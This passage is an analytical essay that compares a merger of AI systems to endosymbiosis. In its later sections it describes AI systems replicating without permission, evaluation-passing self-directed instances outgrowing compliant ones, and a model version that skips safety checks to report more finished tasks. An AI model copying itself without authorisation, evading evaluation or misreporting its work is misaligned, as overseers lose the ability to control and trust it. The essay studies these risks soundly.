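*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the closest evidence. To prevent models from helping with biological weapons, the researchers trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch and left out documents with terms linked to dangerous biology, about 8% of the total. The models did as well as others on unrelated subjects and resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of the missing material, but they could still use the information when someone included it in the prompt. A could therefore control B by supplying knowledge that B lacks, though this is an inference, since the experiment involved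 no second AI system.

If anyone else can supply the same text, the comparison fails, because B is then like an endosymbiont that takes only nutrients from its host. To resemble an organelle, B would have to need something that only A can make. For example, A might retrain B to work from signals inside A's network instead of ordinary text. A rival could then take over B only by imitating those signals or retraining B. Even then, A might not depend on B, just as the alga can live without its nitroplast.

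### Copying an ability and discarding its source

Genes moved from the endosymbiont to the host's nucleus only by accident, so the host cell could not copy an ability whenever it needed one. Meanwhile, it came to rely on the organelle. A host AI system could copy an ability from its partner in a single round of training, test the copy and then stop running the partner. Such easy copying might prevent the mutual dependence that holds the cell together. Even in cells, that dependence is not always permanent, since the ancestors of *Monocercomonoides* lost their mitochondria.

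Whether discarding B pays depends on what the copy costs and how good it is. Suppose B's work is worth v a year and running B costs r a year. Making the copy costs C once. The copy does a fraction q of B's work by value and adds s a year to A's running costs. Over T years, keeping B is worthwhile if

C + T(1 − q)v > T(r − s)

The left side is the cost of copying plus the value lost because the copy is imperfect. The right side is what A saves in running costs. If v is 100, r is 20, s is 5 and C is 60, then A saves 150 over ten years. If q is 0.95, the copy costs 60 + 50 = 110, which is less than 150, so A would do better to discard B. If q is 0.85, the copy costs 60 + 150 = 210, and B is worth keeping. The two choices are equal when q is 0.91.

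The experiments give only a rough idea of q. In every test by Dubiński and colleagues, the student did worse than its teacher, but the tests used data unrelated to the ability, which nobody would choose for deliberate copying. Lee and colleagues repaired damaged networks until the networks reached at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the tasks to be kept, or until they had gone through all the training data once. This suggests that deliberate copying can come close to the original, at least in small models of the same design.

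B would be hard to replace if it were cheap to run. Developers often use distillation to make a smaller, cheaper model from a larger one, so a weaker system may be useful because it is small. If A spent more doing the job itself than running B, s would exceed r, and even a perfect copy that cost nothing to make would not be worth using.

A's copy of B also goes out of date if B keeps learning from something that A cannot observe, such as private records or a machine that B controls, so A would have to copy B repeatedly. This resembles the argument that mitochondria kept some genes because they need them to respond to local conditions.

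B might also be useful as an independent check on A. Suppose A answers 10% of questions wrong and B 20%, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both would then be wrong on only 2% of questions, so comparing their answers would reveal most of A's errors. A copy of B's abilities inside A might make some of the same mistakes as A, so it would be a less useful check.

Subliminal learning gives A another reason to leave B separate. Training on B's outputs could give A unwanted traits that it could not find by inspecting the data. A could instead keep B as a component and use its answers without training on them.

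If A stops running B, it can store B's weights in case the copy turns out to lack something. Storing them is cheaper than continuing to run B. Anthropic describes preserving weights as low-cost, but says the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number. A host lineage that loses an organelle, however, has no backup to restore.

People may also keep a weaker system for reasons unrelated to its capabilities. Anthropic kept Claude Opus 3 available largely because users and researchers valued its character, although newer models were more capable. The company has not promised to do the same for every model it retires.

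## Counterparts of single-parent inheritance and replication control in AI systems

Single-parent inheritance and replication control evolved because cells and mitochondria reproduce, and some leave more descendants than others. Computer files can also be copied, but natural selection acts on copies only if they differ, pass on their differences, and leave more or fewer copies of their own because of those differences.

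### Whether AI systems reproduce

An AI system that copies its own weights makes an exact copy, so it can multiply but cannot evolve, as Hintze (2026) points out in *Self-Replicating Language Models*. Cells, by contrast, occasionally make errors when they copy mitochondrial DNA, and selfish variants begin as these errors.

Hintze showed that small language models can also reproduce with errors that their offspring inherit. The first model had about 1.2 million weights and had learned to write out a single text of about 1,800 characters. The text is a program that builds a new model and trains it on the same text, so that the new model can also write it out. In each of three generations, 14 or 15 of 20 copies of the text were perfect, and the errors in the others all stopped the program from working. Hintze then added comments, which a computer skips when it runs a program. A spelling mistake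 in a comment did no harm, and the model that carried it passed it on to all 20 of its offspring.

To test selection, Hintze started a population of 100 models that copied themselves badly. Each had the same amount of compute for its own training and for producing offspring, so models that needed less compute to train and copied accurately left more working descendants. Over 16 generations, the share of exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%.

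Language models can therefore evolve by natural selection if someone builds them to do so. Large commercial systems do not normally reproduce in this way. Their developers train a new version, test it and decide whether it replaces the old one.

### Humans and AI as one individual

In *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, Rainey describes three routes by which humans and AI might become one evolutionary individual. In the first, the AI persists without reproducing. Its developers keep updating it, and it affects which people do well, much as a change in their environment would. People still have children, but the human-AI combination has no offspring. Rainey therefore thinks this route can prepare for a transition but cannot complete one.

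On another route, AI systems reproduce and evolve as separate lineages, then form partnerships with humans. This route most closely resembles the merger that produced the mitochondrion. The two lineages could develop conflicting interests, so each might need ways to punish a bad partner or choose a better one.

On the remaining route, children inherit AI systems derived from the ones their parents used. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, had already noted that an AI device can reproduce simply by having its algorithms transferred to the child's device. If families reliably passed on AI systems, human and AI would descend together and selection could act on the pair. Rainey considers this the clearest candidate for a new individual.

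In the PNAS opinion article *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey and Michael Hochberg suggest that AI could come to coordinate people's behaviour, memory and decisions, while people supply energy and reproduction. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists the early signs they point to. AI already influences whom people meet and which jobs they get, and people who rely on it for memory and decisions may find it hard to manage without it.

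Rainey and Hochberg accept that the eukaryotic cell is an imperfect comparison. The host and the bacterium were separate lineages that each reproduced, whereas AI is more like agriculture or language because people built it. Most of their evidence also concerns dependence, but two species can depend on each other completely without becoming one individual, as figs and their wasps do.

Both arguments are about humans and AI, but Rainey's test applies to any pair. A combination counts as an evolutionary individual only if it reproduces as a unit, varies, and passes on its variations. Humans reproduce whatever happens to their AI systems, so one member of Rainey's pair already meets the test. If A absorbs B, it is possible that neither reproduces. A single merged system that its developers keep updating would be like the AI on Rainey's first route, but it would have no reproducing partner for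 selection to act on.

The inheritance route is the easiest to adapt to two AI systems, because it would need only a rule that whoever starts a new copy of A also starts a copy of B, along with what the two have learned together. Rainey describes something similar for businesses, in which a company's routines, knowledge and training methods could become part of an AI system. The company's owners could then copy that system into new settings, where it would recruit new staff and produce a company much like the first. If B did the work of the staff, each new company would be a combination of AI systems.

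Rainey also warns that the lineage that begins a transition may not end up in control of it. Humans made AI, for example, but could become the equivalent of mitochondria. Likewise, in a merger of AI systems, A's greater initial ability would not guarantee its control. If B ran the software that determines when the pair is copied, B would have the more important part of the nucleus's role.

### One line of successors

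Single-parent inheritance keeps two parents' mitochondria from competing inside one body. The nearest counterpart for A and B is a rule that only one version of B may run inside the union, with each new version replacing the last. Whether this rule would also prevent such competition depends on where a second version comes from.

Suppose someone forks B so that two copies run side by side. While the copies are identical, it does not matter which one A runs more often, just as it does not matter which of two identical mtDNA molecules a cell copies. They begin to compete when they receive different training. Suppose each version starts with 50 running instances, and A gives more computing power to whichever version reports finishing more tasks. One version reports 10% more because it skips its safety checks. If the ratio of its instances to the other version's grows by 10% a round, the ratio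 after 20 rounds is 1.1²⁰, or about 6.7 to 1, and the version that skips its checks makes up 87% of the total. The union becomes less safe even though each round of allocation looked sensible.

A single approved line of B would prevent this, because a careless version would have no other version to displace, but the only version could still become careless. Uniparental inheritance works together with selection between organisms. A population has many mothers, so lines with faulty mitochondria can die out while others survive. If every union had to use the same version of B, one bad update would reach all of them and leave none for comparison. A better counterpart would limit each union to one version of B but allow that version to differ between unions.

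A copy of B that a third party holds outside the union does not compete for A's computing power or affect what the next version of B inherits. It is more like a free-living relative of an endosymbiont than a second parent's mitochondria. The single-line rule would matter only if the third party trained its copy further and someone brought that copy back into the union, which would resemble paternal leakage. A might still want to ban outside copies, but the ban would mainly remove B's outside option, and the need to avoid internal rivalry does not justify it.

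In the third case, a successor, C, learns from the outputs of both A and B. C is closer to a child with a mixture of its parents' nuclear genes than to one with mitochondria from both parents, even though C, with two parents, seems to break the rule most plainly. When both parents pass on mitochondria, their mtDNA molecules remain separate and one type can out-replicate the other, whereas A's and B's contributions cannot multiply separately in C's single set of weights. The conflict that favours uniparental inheritance would return only if B kept running beside C.

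C's inheritance would also be uneven. Hintze tested this with one parent by training a new network on the outputs of Qwen3-0.6B-Base, a language model with 0.6 billion weights. The new network had the same design but random starting weights. After training on about two billion tokens, it had recovered only about a third of its parent's advantage over guessing on standard tests. Its predictions matched the parent's least on text unlike the parent's usual output, and it retained more of the facts that the parent predicted most confidently.

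More training would improve the copy, though it is unclear by how much. Hintze's best fit to the results levels off at about 41% of the parent's advantage, but a straight line fits equally well. In a successor to A and B, B's rare knowledge would probably disappear first, even if that knowledge was the reason for absorbing B. Developers could reduce the loss by choosing questions that bring out this knowledge, instead of sampling at random as Hintze did.

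### Who may copy and run the systems

Like a host's control over its mitochondria, control over an AI system has separate parts. One party might decide who can copy the weights, another how much computing power each system receives, and another who can start or stop an instance.

A can have one of these powers without the others. Suppose A limits B to 100 running instances but lets B's software choose which version each instance runs. A then controls the number of instances but not their version, and a version that is better at getting itself chosen can spread within the limit. Nematode worms are in much the same position with the selfish deletion *uaDf5*. If A instead controls which version runs but not how many instances start, the approved version could use up the computing power that A needs.

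*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) notes that people currently hold these powers, since they decide which AI systems to deploy, fund and replicate. In its model, people evaluate AI instances and restrict the copying of those that seem to pursue their own goals. For some range of penalties, instances that genuinely comply outgrow those that follow any other strategy, including evading the control.

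A simple calculation shows why evasion matters. Suppose compliant instances multiply by 1.2 in each period and self-directed ones by 1.5. If evaluators catch a fraction c of the self-directed instances and stop copying them, that type multiplies by

1.5(1 − c)

This is less than 1.2 when c is above 20%, so a moderately good evaluation is enough. But if another self-directed type always passes the evaluation, and doing so reduces its growth to 1.3, it still outgrows the compliant type, however many of the other self-directed systems the evaluators catch.

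*Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, warns mainly that people could lose control over how AI systems reproduce. It contrasts a "breeder" scenario, in which people set the standards and control reproduction, with an "ecosystem" scenario, in which AI systems reproduce in an open environment and control erodes. In the ecosystem scenario, they argue, selfish replication reliably leads to cheating and parasitism, even in very simple systems. According to TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'*, they expect any imperfect control over reproduction to select for traits that help systems escape it. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research reports that their remedy is centralised human control that is "absolute and complete".

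The philosopher Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replies that today's AI systems are domesticated because people define the tests and control reproduction at each stage, as dog breeders do. Human Progress's *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?* adds that domestication comes in degrees, since most house cats roam unsupervised and choose their own mates.

In *Reply to Boudry* (2026), Müller and colleagues answer that breeding can go wrong too. Breeders of complex AI systems can judge them only by their behaviour, and a limited number of tests may not reveal a rare but catastrophic failure. For example, if a system fails disastrously once in 10,000 uses, 1,000 tests have about a 90% chance of finding no such failure. The objection is sound, but it does not refute Boudry's description of the present situation, because breeders are still selecting the systems even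 if they choose badly.

If A controlled B's reproduction, A would be the breeder, and humans would control B only indirectly, through A. That control would weaken if A could start new versions of B without permission. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say that regulators need measurable thresholds for deciding when an AI deployment has become evolvable, and that these assessments should cover the whole system of agents around a model. Assessing the whole system would suit a merger, since the union might be able to reproduce even if neither A nor B could do so alone.

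### Tests of self-replication

These controls would be weaker if AI systems could copy themselves without permission. RepliBench, a set of tests from the UK government's AI Security Institute, covers the skills this would require, such as obtaining computing power, copying weights and keeping the new copy running. In results published in 2025, models could do many of the separate tasks in simplified settings, and newer models did better than older ones. The institute judged that the models would probably not succeed under real conditions, where security is tighter and a copy has to survive attempts to remove it.

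Success rates on separate tasks can overstate a system's ability to complete all of them. If a system has an 80% chance of success at each of five independent steps, its chance of completing all five is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A system that can retry failed steps would do better, and one whose first failure alerts a defender would do worse.

Other researchers have tested the whole replication process. Müller and colleagues cite one study in which AI systems replicated themselves without explicit instructions, and another in which they made unauthorised copies by exploiting weaknesses in the target computers. They say that neither result came from evolution, but they think such abilities could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Exact copying would not be enough, because evolution also needs variation that later copies inherit, which the copies might acquire through further training.

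Hintze tested whether AI systems could design replicators that vary. Five of nine leading models, given a description of the test environment, wrote a program that produced a working model with working offspring. Two of seven openly available models with 14 to 32 billion weights also succeeded, but Hintze ran 18 models with up to 30 billion weights locally and none succeeded. The environment supplied the computer and ran the training, so the experiment shows that some models could write a replicator but doesn't show that they could keep one going against opposition.

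Reproducing a large model by training another on its outputs takes a lot of computing time. One weak copy of the 0.6-billion-weight model took about two days on a rented specialist processor. Hintze estimates that 100 copies trained on five times as much text would take about four and a half years on a single consumer graphics card. Copying a weight file takes far less time, so control over the weights matters much more at present than control over training on outputs.

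### Whether AI systems have selfish components

A counterpart of selfish mtDNA would be a component that makes more copies of itself than its rivals do, passes on whatever gave it that advantage, and makes the larger system work worse. An agent that only fails at its work would not qualify, nor would one that uses too much computing power but leaves no copies.

There seems to be no published evidence that such a component has arisen by itself in a deployed multi-agent system. Something similar did arise among tiny models in one of Hintze's experiments. He selected parents in proportion to their replication speed, which he measured as the inverse of the amount of training they used. In generation 17, a mutant that barely trained its offspring filled 99 of the 100 parent slots. None of its offspring could reproduce, and the population died out in the next generation.

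The sterile mutant succeeded so quickly because the rule for choosing parents favored speed, regardless of whether the offspring worked. In a population of 100, a mutant that needs a ten-thousandth as much training as each of the others gets 10,000 ÷ 10,099, or 99%, of the places. By contrast, under the fixed budget in Hintze's other experiment, even a model that needed no training could produce only 40 offspring, compared with 24 for the ancestor.

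The mutant resembles selfish mtDNA only in part. It was a whole replicator competing in a population, while selfish mtDNA spreads among the parts of a single organism. The mutant also left no descendants beyond one generation, whereas *uaDf5* persists in its worms. Still, the experiment shows that a system can select for copying at the expense of function when its designers measure the wrong thing.

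In a multi-agent system, a selfish component could be a whole model or just a saved instruction that each agent copies into the instructions of the agents it starts. To find out whether the instruction was selfish, researchers would need to record which agents copied it from which others, then compare the performance of systems with and without it. Gitschlag and colleagues separated selection within worms from selection between worms in much the same way. A rising number of copies would not be enough evidence, because useful instructions also spread.

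### Selection and design

The host's control over its mitochondria evolved through natural selection. Hosts with poor control left fewer descendants, and better methods accumulated over many generations. If A absorbed B, A or its developers would have to add equivalent controls deliberately, unless there were many such merged systems and they reproduced, so that selection could act on them.

Selection can produce a kind of replication control in software. In another of Hintze's experiments, a line of code made random changes to the weights each model passed to its offspring. In 12 of 100 populations at the highest mutation rate, mutations independently turned the end of this line into a comment, which the computer ignored, so the weights stopped changing. Models with this mutation took over because they no longer produced broken offspring, but the populations could no longer adapt.

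Selection can favour excluding a selfish variant only once that variant exists, but A's developers could act earlier by limiting B to one version from the start. They could also preserve some variation between unions, even if each union would copy more reliably without it.

Design also depends more heavily on choosing the right goal. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares three ways a population can adapt to a changed environment. In Darwinian evolution, individuals that happen to behave better leave more offspring. In Lamarckian evolution, individuals also pass on what they have learned. In agent-directed evolution, individuals generate several variants of themselves, evaluate them and keep the best. If learning is effective enough, agent-directed evolution is the fastest and Darwinian evolution the slowest.

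Their model has two possible actions. In each generation, only one action succeeds, and it is the same one for everybody. If the first action succeeds with probability p, a lineage grows fastest in the long run when a fraction p of its members choose that action. If a different fraction, f, choose it, the loss in growth per generation is

p ln(p/f) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − f))

Suppose p is 0.7 and half of the lineage chooses the first action. The loss is 0.08, so the lineage's growth factor in a typical generation is about 8% smaller than it could be. Now suppose the lineage searches for improvements using an evaluation that wrongly treats 0.9 as the best fraction. As f rises from 0.5 to 0.9, its score improves but the loss increases to 0.15, and generating more variants only makes this happen sooner.

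In the model, natural selection can eventually correct such a mistake because it acts on how many offspring individuals leave, not on the evaluation. The correction may be slow, and it requires competing lineages that behave better. A single union of A and B would have no competitors, so if its designers rewarded the wrong behaviour in B, the error would last until someone noticed it and changed the evaluation.
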